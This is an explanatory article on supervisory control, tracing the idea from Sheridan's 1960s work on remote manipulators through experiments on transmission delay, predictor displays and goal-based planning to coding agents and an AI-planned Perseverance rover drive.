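# Supervisory control in human-machine systems: how people set goals for machines and how the two communicate

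## What supervisory control is and where the idea came from

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for a machine and checks on its progress from time to time, while the machine handles the moment-to-moment control. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed the idea in the 1960s for mechanical arms that had to work far from their operators. The term now also covers a pilot using an autopilot, an operator in a power station's control room, and a programmer who hands a job to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to pursue a task by taking many actions with tools.

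One of the first cases the engineers considered was an arm on the Moon with its operator on Earth. Suppose the arm has to pick up a rock and put it in a box. Someone or something has to repeatedly sense where the hand is, compare that with where it should be, and move it. This cycle is called a control loop, and manual control, full automation and supervisory control differ in who or what runs it.

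In manual control the operator closes the control loop. She watches a television picture, pushes a joystick, sees the hand move and corrects it. Each signal takes more than a second to cross the distance, so the work is very slow. In full automation the machine closes the loop by following a program that engineers wrote before launch, and nobody changes the goal while it runs. If the rock turns out to be half buried, the job fails unless the program covers that case. In supervisory control the machine also closes the loop, but only for a stretch. The operator, now a supervisor, orders it to grasp a particular rock. The arm reaches out, registers contact through its touch sensors, closes its fingers and reports. She looks at the result and gives the next order or revises the last one, which closes a second, slower loop around the fast one. The machine's span of autonomy is the stretch of time,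 space or instructions for which it acts without input from her.

In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, a paper on research needs for work in space, the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan gave reasons for keeping a human operator. Many tasks in space are too unpredictable for a preprogrammed machine, and a special device for a one-time job would be too heavy and expensive. Sending the operator to the site, however, is dangerous and requires expensive life support. Sheridan, whose work appears throughout most of this history, thought it self-defeating to frame the problem as humans against robots, and wanted to know how the two could cooperate.

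### The definition

Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) define supervisory control in a strict and a broad sense in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council. In the strict sense, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes a control loop through sensors, effectors (parts that act, such as motors and grippers) and the task. The broad sense also covers a computer that closes no loop but condenses raw data for display or expands a short order into many detailed actions, even without immediate feedback.

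The supervisor may not know which kind of machine she has, since she sees and acts only through the computer. But if a rock on the Moon shifts as the arm grasps it, an arm that senses as it moves can follow the rock, while one that runs a fixed series of motions will miss it and move on to the box empty.

The term "supervisory control" comes from the management of people. A supervisor gives general directives, and her staff turn them into detailed actions and report back with a summary of the results. How involved she has to be depends on how capable the staff are, and Sheridan and Hennessy expected the same to be true of machines. In their simplest example, which requires hardly any capability from the machine, an elevator operator sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button, which reverses the automatic closing. Sheridan used "telerobotics" for almost the same thing, a remote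 machine with a human supervisor, but noted that under supervisory control the machine can be in the same room.

Two other fields also use the term "supervisory control". In the theory of discrete-event systems, the "supervisor" is itself an automatic controller, which blocks certain events to keep a system within its specification. In industry, SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) is the equipment that gathers readings from pipelines, power grids and similar systems and sends settings back to them.

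### The block diagram and the supervisor's five functions

In his keynote paper "Man-Machine Communication for Symbiotic Control," Sheridan drew the arrangement as three blocks in a row (in Parker and Weisbin, 1989, *1988 Workshop on Human-Machine Symbiotic Systems Proceedings*). The human operator is on one side, the computer is in the middle, and the controlled process is on the other side. In the lunar case, the process is the arm together with the rock and the box. The operator sends supervisory commands to the computer, which sends control signals to the process. Measured data return from the process to the computer, which turns them into displays for the operator. No arrow joins the operator directly to the process, so she learns about the rock only through the computer.

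For a distant machine, the middle box is two computers. Sheridan and Hennessy describe one that interprets the person's commands and gives advice, and another that handles the task and runs the fast loop. The long radio link lies between them, so its delay doesn't affect the fast loop, where the sensing, comparing and moving all happen at the far end.

The supervisor's own work falls into five functions:

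- **Plan:** find out what the task requires and what the machine can do, then choose goals and limits.
- **Teach:** turn the plan into instructions that the computer can execute.
- **Monitor:** watch the execution and make small adjustments to the settings.
- **Intervene:** break into the automatic loop to stop a task, start another, or take over by hand in an emergency.
- **Learn:** draw from the run whatever will make the next plan better.

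The list includes steering only as something the supervisor may do when she intervenes. Sheridan and Hennessy therefore describe her behavior as more intermittent than continuous, and as more thinking than hand-eye coordination. Supervisory control is physically easier for her, but it depends on her judgment, and they warn that it remains vulnerable to errors in that judgment.

### Two channels and four kinds of message

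The supervisor and the computer communicate over two channels. The command channel carries the supervisor's intent to the machine, and the report channel carries the state of the machine and the task back to her. In Sheridan's 1988 keynote, each channel also has a return direction for clarification, which makes four kinds of message. The table lists them, with examples from the lunar arm.

| Channel | Main direction | Return direction |
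|---|---|---|
| Command channel | Supervisor to machine: a command ("pick up the rock beside the box") | Machine to supervisor: how it has interpreted the command, or a question about it (an outline on the screen around the rock it has selected) |
| Report channel | Machine to supervisor: the present state (the fingers are closed and the hand is rising) | Supervisor to machine: a query about the state ("is the rock slipping?"), which the machine answers |

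A message's subject determines its channel, regardless of which way the message travels. A machine's question to the supervisor about what a command means belongs to the command channel, and the supervisor's question to the machine about its grip belongs to the report channel. A design can be strong in one channel and weak in the other. For example, a robot arm might confirm every command perfectly and then work for ten minutes without reporting anything.

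Any of the four messages can be analogic, symbolic, or a mix of the two. An analogic message resembles what it stands for, as a joystick movement or a camera picture does, while a symbolic message uses words or numbers. Sheridan warned against treating the messages separately, because they are closely coupled. For example, if the supervisor has misread the state of the arm, her next command will be wrong even if the machine repeats it back clearly.

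In 1988, the return direction of the command channel was the least developed of the four. Command languages for industrial robots were close to plain lists of commands, each triggering one action. Sheridan thought engineers were far from building a machine that could indicate which part of an instruction it had understood and which it had not, so that the person could give an example or rephrase it. Such exchanges are now ordinary with AI agents.

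### Why four models have to agree

Messages refer to things such as a rock, a direction or a step in a plan, and those things can be described in four places. The supervisor has a mental model, made up of her beliefs about how the machine works and what it is doing. The computer has an internal model, from which it calculates its movements. The command language contains a third model, because it has words or levers for some things and none for others. The display contains a fourth, because it shows some variables and leaves others out. Sheridan required the person's model and the computer's to be consistent with each other, the command language and the display to take a corresponding form, and all four to match the real task in space and time. He offered no experiment to support this and said that part of it was obvious.

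Suppose the camera on the Moon faces the arm from the front, and the rock appears on the screen to the left of the hand. The supervisor orders the hand to move left, but the computer moves it away from the rock. Her order fits the picture and the computer carries it out correctly, but the computer measures directions from the arm's base, where left is the opposite of left on the screen. Either a picture drawn as seen from the arm's base or a command language that lets her point at the rock on the screen would remove the conflict.

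Other mismatches are harder to spot. If the computer slows the arm because the rock is heavy, but the display doesn't show weight, the supervisor may mistake the slowness for a fault and interrupt a movement that was going well. If she knows that the rock is brittle, but the command language has no term for a gentle grip, she can't convey this to the machine.

Engineers of ordinary controls had encountered the simplest form of this long before. A driver turns the top of a steering wheel toward the side where the car should go, and the wheel is easy to use because its movement matches the result. Sometimes the match depends only on habit. Americans push a light switch up for "on", but as Sheridan pointed out, most of the world does the opposite. Someone who grew up with one convention will keep making errors under the other, even when the switch is wired correctly.

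For the person and the computer to agree, their models must predict the same result from the same command, at least for the parts of the task that a command or display can represent. The models cannot be identical, because the two have different kinds of knowledge. In a table in the same keynote, Sheridan lists the knowledge each would have about the task. The computer has physical equations and a record of past runs, while the person has intuitive physics and lessons from experience. For planning, the computer has procedures, and the person has the laws, institutional policies and cultural norms that apply. Much of the person's knowledge could not be written into a computer in 1988.

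### From the hot cell to the AI agent

Remote handling began as manual control. According to Sheridan's account, Raymond Goertz at Argonne National Laboratory developed the first modern "master-slave" manipulators around 1945 for work with radioactive material. The operator stood outside a shielded room, called a hot cell, and moved a master arm. Tapes and cables made a second arm inside copy the movement. Electric and hydraulic drives soon replaced these mechanical linkages, and closed-circuit television replaced the direct view into the cell, so the operator could sit at any distance. The operator was still part of the control loop, however, and by the mid-1960s laboratory experiments and the Surveyor lander on the Moon had shown how delay affects such a loop.

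The other root of the idea lies in computing. J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, compared the instructions people give to computers with the instructions they give to each other. A computer program of the time specified every step and its order, which Licklider called a course. An instruction to a person specifies a goal, and supplies a criterion by which that person will know when the task is done. Nobody leaves Boston for Los Angeles with a detailed specification of the route, he remarked; travelers keep reducing the distance that remains. His traveler is running a control loop, and a machine that is to accept a goal in place of a course must be able to run one too. (Norbert Wiener warned in the same year that such a machine may pursue the stated goal and miss the one its owner wanted.)

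Licklider saw two ways to achieve this. Programs might work out their own procedures for reaching a goal, though so far they had done so only in demonstrations. Or a person might string together ready-made routines, calling each by name. He thought the second way was simpler and likely to come sooner, and complained that researchers had neglected it.

The MIT group brought the two roots together. In the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed a computer-controlled remote unit for tasks on the Moon and beyond, which could make limited decisions of its own under supervision from home base. Their conference paper of the same year, *Supervisory control of manipulation* (Ferrell and Sheridan, 1967), suggested that the person leave the immediate control loop and set successive subgoals for a remote system of motors, hands and a small computer. They contrasted this with inhibitory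 control, in which the machine learns habitual paths of movement and keeps following them while the person overrides the wrong moves. Both schemes relieve the operator of continuous steering, but under inhibitory control she corrects a machine that has not been given her goal, whereas in Ferrell and Sheridan's scheme she is the strategic planner.

An early test from the same laboratory tried Licklider's second way on a very small scale. McCandlish (1967), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, simulated a pair of mechanical fingers on a PDP-1 computer with a screen. The operator turned two knobs to move the fingers, grasped a block, carried it across the screen and set it down in a narrow hole. McCandlish also programmed three routines for the parts that needed the most precision: grasping and lifting the block, finding the hole, and lowering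 and releasing the block. The operator could switch on any of them when he chose. While a routine ran, the knobs had no effect. The operator regained control when the routine finished or he switched it off.

The routines had some advantages where the task was hard to do by direct control, but operators needed more training to use them. The routines eased the operator's perceptual burden more than they shortened the job. McCandlish also reported, as anecdote, that operators wanted to keep seeing the fingers while a routine ran, to stay confident that it was doing what they had intended. This was early evidence that people still want feedback on a movement after handing over control of it. The task was simple enough to automate completely, but McCandlish chose not to so that there would be some interaction to study. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how large the benefit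 would be on real work.

A decade later, researchers had undersea work in mind as well as the Moon. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles, especially their arms and sensors. They covered undersea tasks, control hardware, programming languages for manipulators and what was then known of human performance, and considered theoretical models of a person supervising a partly autonomous system. Later writers cite the report mostly for its scale of levels of automation, which ranks systems by how much the machine decides and how much it reports to the person or requests from them.

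By then supervisory control was also in use well beyond remote arms. Sheridan and Hennessy listed aircraft, ships, chemical plants, power generation and factory robots among its applications. In most of these it arose independently of remote handling, as automatic controllers became good enough to run the fast loop and left the people in the cockpit or control room to supervise. Industrial robots developed differently. According to Sheridan's (2020) *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, a history that runs to 1985, factories first used robots for paint spraying and spot welding in production runs long enough to justify the cost of programming. When the runs got shorter, teaching the robot each new task became a costly bottleneck, and an operator often had to stand by in case something went wrong. Like the lunar arm, the factory robot now needed a quick way to receive a goal and a person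 to watch over it.

AI agents are the latest addition to the machines that people supervise. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) started from Sheridan's five functions to study 19 experienced software developers who use coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. They had to rearrange the functions because Sheridan had mostly described machines that executed goals or instructions a person had specified, while a coding agent decides for itself much of how to do the job. The strict 1984 definition still fits coding agents well. An agent senses by reading files and running tests, acts by editing code and issuing commands, and repeats this loop many times before the developer looks at the result.

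## Why delay and narrow channels lead to machines with goals

A developer who gives a job to a coding agent could often do it herself, only more slowly, but the operator of an arm on the Moon has less choice about whether to delegate. Her picture of the arm is always out of date, so steering it continuously causes errors that skill can only partly correct.

### Steering by a late picture

Suppose the operator follows a simple rule: the farther the hand appears to be from the rock, the faster she drives it toward the rock. Let x(t) be the hand's real distance from the rock at time t. Let T be the round-trip delay, which is the time her command takes to reach the arm plus the time the picture takes to come back. Her rule then gives

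x'(t) = −K x(t − T)

The left side is the hand's speed, which depends on where the hand was T seconds ago. The constant K is how strongly she reacts. With K = 1 per second, a gap of 10 centimeters makes her drive the hand at 10 centimeters per second. Without delay, any positive K closes the gap, and a larger K closes it sooner.

With a round trip of 3 seconds, K = 1 is far too high. The hand starts 10 centimeters from the rock and reaches it after one second, but the screen shows the hand at its starting point for two more seconds, so she keeps driving it forward. When the picture first moves, the hand is already 20 centimeters past the rock. It gets 25 centimeters past before it turns back, then swings to more than half a meter from the rock on the side where it started, and the swings keep growing.

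To find the limit, look for the K at which the swings neither grow nor shrink. A steady swing has the form x(t) = cos(ωt), and its rate of change is −ω sin(ωt). According to the equation, this must equal −K cos(ωt − ωT). The two match when ωT = π/2, so that the delay is a quarter of a cycle, and K = ω. The swings therefore die out only if

KT < π/2 ≈ 1.57

For T = 3 seconds, K must stay below about 0.52 per second. Just under that value, the hand still swings back and forth many times before it settles. It settles without oscillating only if the gap can shrink as a plain decay, x(t) = e^(−rt). Substituting this into the equation gives K = r e^(−rT), which is never larger than 1/(eT). So KT can be at most 1/e, about 0.37, and K at most about 0.12 per second. At that setting, the gap takes about eleven seconds to shrink to a tenth of its size.

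A real operator is less mechanical than this, and the equation leaves out the arm's inertia, but the underlying problem is the same. O'Brien (1996) reviews the subject in *Task-level Control for Networked Telerobotics* and attributes the harm done by delay to its destabilizing effect on feedback loops. He adds that whether a delay is long or short depends on the machine's speed. A two-second delay hardly matters for a robot that takes half a minute to respond, but it is a serious problem for one that responds in half a second.

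### Moving and waiting

Before anyone had run the experiments, some engineers guessed that delay would make remote manipulation impossible. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, measured its effect on a simple task and found that they could sometimes predict the completion time from measurements that didn't depend on the delay. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, explained that most operators coped by adopting, without being told to, what he called a move-and-wait strategy. The operator makes one movement without feedback, stops, waits one full delay for the picture to catch up, and then makes the next movement. Because her hand stays still while she waits, the picture is correct by the time she acts on it, so the growing swings can't start.

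She pays for this in time. Leaving aside her reaction time, the rule is

time with delay ≈ time without delay + (number of waits × T)

A job that takes 20 seconds without delay and requires eight waits takes about 44 seconds with a 3-second delay and about 68 seconds with a 6-second delay. The number of waits depends on how much precision the job requires. For positioning in one dimension, Ferrell found that the number of waits followed a simple statistical model of task difficulty.

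Ferrell's "minimal manipulator" could only move in two directions and grasp. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the test with an arm that had six degrees of freedom, close to those of a human arm. He created the delay by running one videotape through two recorders, the first recording the camera's picture and the second playing it back 3.5 seconds later. Three subjects stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another, and fitted a plate over a peg, each at an easier and a harder scale. Completion time again rose in a straight line with the number of waits. The delay took its greatest toll on the final positioning, where the task required the most precision. (Black put the real round trip to the Moon at five to six seconds, if the signal goes through relay satellites.)

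*Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a later study of remote surgery, found that subjects tracing a path switched to moving and pausing once the delay exceeded about 1.5 seconds. This kept them accurate but made them slow. When the experimenters imposed a pace to prevent the pauses, accuracy tended to fall sharply beyond the same delay, and some subjects couldn't finish within the 90 seconds allowed.

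Moving and waiting makes delayed manual control possible, but the operator spends much of her time watching a motionless hand. Engineers tried two ways to save her time. One was to show her the predicted result of a movement before the real picture arrived. The other was to let the arm make small corrections itself, which meant she had to tell it what the corrections were for.

### Narrow channels and predicted pictures

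The operator of an untethered undersea vehicle receives limited, delayed pictures because the vehicle has to communicate by sound, which takes about a second to travel 1,600 meters through water. In *Superman*, their 1979 report on a system for supervised manipulation, Brooks and Sheridan gave typical capacities of 30,000 bits per second for an acoustic link, 300,000 for a coaxial cable and 3 million for an optical fiber. An acoustic link can't carry the steady flow of pictures that manual control needs. A supervisory command uses very little of the link's capacity, because a short code can stand for a long series of movements.

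In *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, Verplank calculated the delay for a vehicle at about 5,000 feet. A coarse television picture of 80,000 bits, sent at 10,000 bits per second, takes eight seconds to transmit. Signals take another second to travel each way, so at least ten seconds pass between the camera taking a picture and the vehicle receiving the operator's response. Meanwhile, the vehicle is still carrying out her earlier commands.

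His remedy was a predictor display. A computer on the surface applies the operator's commands to a simple model of the vehicle and draws a symbol on the old picture where the vehicle should be by now. The operator steers the symbol, which responds without delay. Verplank tested this in a simulation where the operator had to follow two straight ridges across random terrain. Without the symbol, the operator could keep track of a ridge only at extremely slow speed, and following one ridge took about five minutes and 40 pictures. With the symbol, the whole course took three minutes and 23 pictures.

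Verplank also tried sending a picture only when the operator asked for one. Operators took about as long to complete the course but used between a third and a half as many pictures. Having to request pictures encouraged them to move, stop and look, which avoided the confusion of a picture taken mid-movement. Verplank called his results preliminary because he had tested only one combination of delays and a very simple vehicle.

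The simulation also left out currents. The symbol shows where the vehicle should be if nothing outside the model has affected it, so if a current pushes the vehicle sideways, the symbol stays on course until the next picture arrives. The lunar arm has the same problem. A predictor can show the hand closing around the rock, but not the rock slipping out. Only the arm's own sensors can detect the slip in time, and the arm can use that information only if it has been given a goal, such as grasping and lifting the rock, rather than just an instruction to move 5 centimeters left.

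### McCandlish's test of delay and routines

McCandlish's simulation, with its block, fingers and three automatic routines, was an early test of this reasoning. The four subjects, including McCandlish himself, were male graduate students of engineering. He told them to avoid errors and to use as few commands as possible, where a command was any change in the setting of a knob or switch. They knew that he was timing them, but he asked them not to hurry.

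In the first phase, with delays up to 3.2 seconds and no routines, the subjects first steered continuously, then switched to moving and waiting, as Ferrell's operators had done. McCandlish saw the growing swings of an unstable loop only once, when an inexperienced visitor tried to maneuver a heavy, sluggish block with a delay of 3.2 seconds.

For the second phase he made the hole tighter, counted squeezing the block too hard or touching the ground with the fingers as an error, and lengthened the delay to as much as 12.8 seconds. The work was hard, and a visiting audience applauded one subject, D.B., for completing a run. The table gives each subject's average time in seconds over ten completed runs; S.M. is McCandlish.

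| Delay | D.B. | K.C. | S.M. |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 91 | 72 |
| 3.2 seconds | 119 | 127 | 120 |
| 8.0 seconds | 174 | 198 | 167 |
| 12.8 seconds | 260 | 230 | 287 |

The times fit Ferrell's rule fairly well. Dividing the extra time by the delay gives between 9 and 17 waits per run for each subject, whatever the delay.

D.B. and K.C. then did the task with the routines. The next table compares their averages with those for manual control.

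| Delay and method | D.B.: seconds | D.B.: commands | K.C.: seconds | K.C.: commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay, manual | 90 | 20.0 | 91 | 22.0 |
| No delay, three routines | 140 | 18.7 | 129 | 17.1 |
| 12.8 seconds, manual | 260 | 32.2 | 230 | 24.2 |
| 12.8 seconds, three routines | 207 | 20.5 | 286 | 16.4 |

At the long delay, both men used about a third fewer commands with the routines. K.C. took almost a minute longer, while D.B. finished almost a minute sooner. D.B.'s improvement probably came from practice, because when he later repeated the manual runs at the same delay, he averaged 210 seconds, practically the same as with the routines. Without delay, the routines made the job take about 50 percent longer, which irritated both men.

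McCandlish had expected the routines to save time at the long delay by removing many of the waits. But the operators still waited to see whether each routine had worked. The routines were also slow, since they brought the block to a stop before going on, and the simulated block was heavy and took a long time to settle. Even so, both men found the task much easier with the routines at the 12.8-second delay, and D.B. objected when he had to do without them again.

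The experiment had only two subjects, so it doesn't show how people in general would perform. McCandlish's significance tests compare repeated runs by the same man, so they support only the claim that D.B. and K.C. used fewer commands. He had also asked them for few commands rather than speed, and one switch that replaces several knob movements is almost bound to lower the count. Fewer commands are still useful when each one has to cross a slow or narrow link. But the experiment doesn't show that handing over part of a task makes it faster, which would require a good routine.

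McCandlish also narrowed the report channel. He replaced the continuous picture with a 0.6-second glimpse about every four seconds, and then replaced the moving glimpse with a still. One novice took 176 seconds with stills and 140 with moving glimpses, but he did all the runs with stills first, so practice may explain the difference. For D.B. and K.C., the type of glimpse made no significant difference to the average time or the number of commands. D.B. preferred the stills because he found them less confusing.

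Occasional still pictures were therefore enough to do the job, but the job took longer. In the first phase, with a light block and no delay, replacing the continuous view with glimpses had raised the average time from 61 to 80 seconds but hardly changed the number of commands. Operators also seemed to want occasional snapshots for reassurance while a routine ran. Later researchers used mathematics to study how often a supervisor needs to look.

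### Gains without any delay

If delay were the only reason for supervisory control, an operator sitting next to the arm would have no use for it. Brooks and Sheridan tested this with SUPERMAN, a computer connected to a six-degree-of-freedom Argonne arm. An operator could teach the computer by moving the arm and pressing buttons. They also intended to test it with delay and with slow pictures, but didn't have these conditions ready in time, so they tested it only under the conditions that most favor manual control.

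They compared supervisory control with four manual methods. In two, the operator controlled the speed of the hand with switches or a joystick. In the other two, she moved a master arm and the slave arm copied its position, with or without force feedback. Force feedback lets the operator feel through the master arm what the slave arm is pushing against. The six tasks imitated undersea work: fetching a tool from a rack, putting it back, unscrewing a nut, sorting 13 blocks into two buckets, turning a valve, and digging with a shovel. A curtain hid the arm, and the operator watched it through one or two television cameras.

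To remove a nut under supervisory control, the operator guided the hand to the nut and pressed a button. The computer then turned the nut half a revolution and pulled. If the force on the hand showed that the nut was still on its bolt, the computer turned it again. This worked for any nut the operator pointed out, wherever it was. McCandlish's routines had used sensors in a similar way, but only on a drawing of a block.

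In the conference paper *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, by Brooks and Sheridan, the subjects were Brooks himself, who had over 200 hours of practice, four trained subjects with about 20 hours each, and two novices with three hours each. Three people did each of the first four tasks and only one did the valve and digging tasks, with five runs under each condition. Brooks and Sheridan reduced the full design from 1,120 runs to 680, partly by calculating some of the supervisory times. For the nut and valve tasks, they took the time an operator needed to bring the hand into place manually and added the computer's fixed time for the rest of the task.

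Supervisory control was faster than the switches and the joystick on all six tasks. It was also faster than the master arm without force feedback at handling tools and removing the nut, where feeling the contact matters, but slower at sorting and digging, which hardly require a sense of touch. The master arm with force feedback was generally slightly faster than supervisory control. Brooks and Sheridan concluded that supervisory control improves on every manual method except the master arm with force feedback, though their results for sorting and digging are a little less favorable than that.

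The gains were largest for fetching and returning tools. The rack never moved, so the operator only had to press a button. Novices gained more than trained subjects, as one would expect if the computer supplies a skill they lack. Error rates were lower under supervisory control, though for fetching tools the advantage over a master arm was probably too small to be statistically reliable. Supervision also introduced a new error. When sorting blocks in quick succession, subjects sometimes pressed the wrong button, and the computer put the block into the wrong bucket.

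In principle, a computer could copy an operator's best movements and be at least as fast. Brooks and Sheridan attributed the remaining gap to the time the computer spent on calculations and to its stiff movements, whereas people adapted theirs as they went along. Both are limits of the computers of that time. Brooks and Sheridan also allowed rest periods between the manual runs because the subjects complained of fatigue and boredom, but ran the supervisory trials back to back without hearing such complaints. They hadn't planned to measure this difference.

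McCandlish tested slow routines in a simulation with a long delay and found no reliable saving of time. Brooks and Sheridan tested capable routines on a real arm without delay and did find savings. They predicted that delay or poor pictures would increase the advantage of supervisory control, but neither experiment tested this. The prediction is likely to be correct, because the rule for waits adds much less time to a routine that runs at the far end than to manual work.

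### Driving on Mars

The communication delay makes manual control impractical on Mars. A signal took about twenty minutes to reach the Perseverance rover in December 2025, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. If the operators had used a move-and-wait strategy, advancing the rover ten meters at a time and looking at a picture after each step, a 246-meter drive would have required about 25 waits of forty minutes each. That is more than sixteen hours, even with an uninterrupted radio link. Perseverance covered that distance in two and a half hours on December 10.

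It could do so because its operators send it a route instead of steering it. *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, describes the usual procedure. Human planners at JPL study images of the terrain and data on the rover's condition, then sketch a route as a series of waypoints, fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. The waypoints are usually no more than 100 meters apart, to keep the rover away from hazards. The team sends the plan through NASA's Deep Space Network of radio antennas, the rover carries it out, and the planners see the results afterward. Space.com's *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI* describes this as daily work, which makes the rover's span of autonomy roughly one Martian day, or sol.

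Between waypoints the rover controls its own driving. Its navigation system, AutoNav, builds a height map of the ground ahead, compares possible paths and steers around obstacles. But it sees the terrain only from the rover's height and can't plan far ahead. The planners have pictures from orbit, so they choose the general route and leave individual rocks to AutoNav. A mistake in the route can strand a rover permanently, as happened in 2009 when an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got out.

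For the drives of December 8 and 10, 2025 (sols 1,707 and 1,709 of the mission), the JPL team also gave part of the planning to Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic that can interpret images. Claude analyzed pictures from an orbiting camera together with slope data, identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and laid out a continuous path with waypoints. According to Anthropic, the model built the path from ten-meter segments, critiqued and revised its own draft, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. The rover drove 210 meters on the first day and 246 on the second.

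Before sending the plans, JPL's engineers ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 variables. Like Verplank's predictor, the twin shows the likely result before the real one can arrive, but the engineers use it to approve a whole drive rather than to steer. They also compared the route with pictures taken from the ground, which Claude had not seen. These showed sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the planners divided the route more finely there.

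Anthropic reports that the engineers estimate this method will halve route-planning time. That is a forecast based on two drives, published by the company that makes the model. Claude worked on Earth, on the supervisor's side of the delay, where it took over much of her planning and command writing. The rover itself became no more independent, since it received waypoints as before and AutoNav still had to find the way between them.

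## How a goal is put into a command

Giving a machine waypoints, as operators do with Perseverance, is one of several ways to tell it what to do. In his 1988 keynote, included in Parker and Weisbin's proceedings, Sheridan described three ways of teaching a robot: giving it the whole course, giving it key points along the course, or stating a goal with constraints and criteria. The table adds manual control and splits the commands into four forms, using the example of the lunar arm that has to put a rock in a box.

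| Form of command | What the person states | What the machine fills in |
|---|---|---|
| Copied movement | Every movement, as she makes it | Only the motor control needed to follow her hand |
| Recorded demonstration | Every movement, once | The repetitions |
| Waypoints | A few positions for the hand: above the rock, at the rock, above the box | The path and speed between them |
| Goal with constraints and criteria | The result (rock in the box), the limits (stay clear of the camera) and what to favor (saving power) | The whole sequence of movements |

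Further down the table, the person specifies less and the machine needs more knowledge. A machine that repeats a demonstration needs only a memory. McCandlish mentions Unimate, an early industrial robot that workers could lead by the hand through a set of motions. Such a robot works well as long as its surroundings don't change, but it also reproduces the teacher's hesitations and unsteady movements, which Sheridan saw no point in passing on. Waypoints leave out these flaws. Air traffic controllers give waypoints to pilots, who fly from one to the next by rules that both sides agreed on beforehand. A machine that receives only a goal needs a model of its surroundings and of how its own actions change them.

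A movement for the machine to copy is an analogic command, while a goal is usually given as a symbolic command. Analogic commands suit positions and shapes that have no names, such as the exact angle for approaching an uneven rock. Symbolic commands suit named actions that the supervisor wants done more than once. Many useful commands combine the two.

### Teaching a task once

SUPERMAN, whose operators taught it by moving the arm and pressing buttons, used such a combination. Brooks and Sheridan describe how it could repeat a task in another place without further teaching. The operator moved the hand to the new starting point, for example onto another nut, and signaled the computer to begin. The computer determined where the task was from the hand's position and which task to do from the signal.

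This works because the computer can treat a taught movement as a movement relative to the starting point. If s is the starting position during teaching and x is a later position of the hand, then the matching position in the new place is

x′ = s′ + R(x − s)

Here s′ is the new starting position and R is the rotation from the old orientation of the hand to the new one. Suppose that during teaching the hand started at (40, 10), in centimeters, and pulled back to (45, 10). The new nut is at (20, 30) and is rotated a quarter turn counterclockwise from the old one. R turns the 5-centimeter pull to the right into a 5-centimeter pull upward on the plan, so the hand moves to (20, 35).

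SUPERMAN could keep the original coordinates for certain objects, such as the bucket for the nuts, which doesn't move when the operator chooses a different nut. But a person still had to teach the procedure first, wherever the task was.

### The goal as a target state

In his thesis, *State Space Models of Remote Manipulation Tasks*, which Sheridan supervised, Whitney (1968) worked out how a computer could find the procedure on its own. He represented a task as a set of states, each defined by the positions of the gripper and the objects and by whether the gripper is open or closed. Each elementary command, such as "open" or "move left one unit", changes the present state into a neighboring one and has a weight, which can stand for time, fuel, risk or the operator's preference. The operator's goal is a target state, and the plan is the path to it with the lowest total weight.

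In an example adapted from Whitney's, a gripper and a block share a line with five positions. The gripper is at position 4, closed, and the block is at 2. The operator wants the block at 5 and the gripper at 3, closed. Opening, closing, grasping and releasing cost 1 each. Moving one position costs 2 with the gripper closed, 3 with it open and 4 with the block in it. The closed gripper can't pass through the block, but the open gripper can straddle it. The cheapest plan is:

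| Command | Gripper afterward | Block afterward | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move left | 3, closed | 2 | 2 |
| Open | 3, open | 2 | 3 |
| Move left | 2, open | 2 | 6 |
| Grasp | 2, holding the block | 2 | 7 |
| Carry right three positions | 5, holding the block | 5 | 19 |
| Release | 5, open | 5 | 20 |
| Move left | 4, open | 5 | 23 |
| Close | 4, closed | 5 | 24 |
| Move left | 3, closed | 5 | 26 |

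Without being told, the computer works out that it must approach the block before grasping it, based on which commands are possible in each state. It uses the costs to choose among plans that work. If the gripper opened at position 4 instead of 3, for instance, the plan would still work, but its total cost would be 27.

To find the path, the computer uses the fact that the cheapest route to a state must begin with the cheapest route to the state just before it. If D(s) is the lowest cost of reaching state s from the start, then

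D(s) = min [D(r) + c(r, s)]

where r runs over the states from which a single command leads to s, and c(r, s) is the cost of that command. One method that Whitney used sets D to zero at the start and to infinity everywhere else. It then goes through the states again and again, lowering D wherever it finds a cheaper route, until nothing changes. He also discussed A*, a new method at the time, which adds an estimate of the remaining cost so that the search tries promising states first.

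The operator can influence a plan without dictating it by changing the costs. If she assigns a high cost to passing close to a fragile object, the path will keep away from it where possible. In one of Whitney's examples, the gripper has to take a long bar through narrow doorways, and the lowest-cost path begins by moving away from the goal because the detour saves two rotations.

A target state also covers things the operator may not have thought about. Whitney described a table divided by a wall with one doorway, which an object is blocking. The operator asks for a second object to be moved to the far side and changes nothing else in the state. The computer moves the obstacle aside, takes the second object through, and then puts the obstacle back in the doorway, because the target state still includes it there.

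### How hints shrink the search

The line with one block has 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 states, because the gripper and the block can each be in five positions and the gripper can be open or closed. In three dimensions, with ten positions along each axis, the gripper and the block each have 1,000 possible positions, so there are two million states. Each additional object multiplies the number by 1,000. Most of these states are irrelevant to the task, but a computer given only the target may have to evaluate them.

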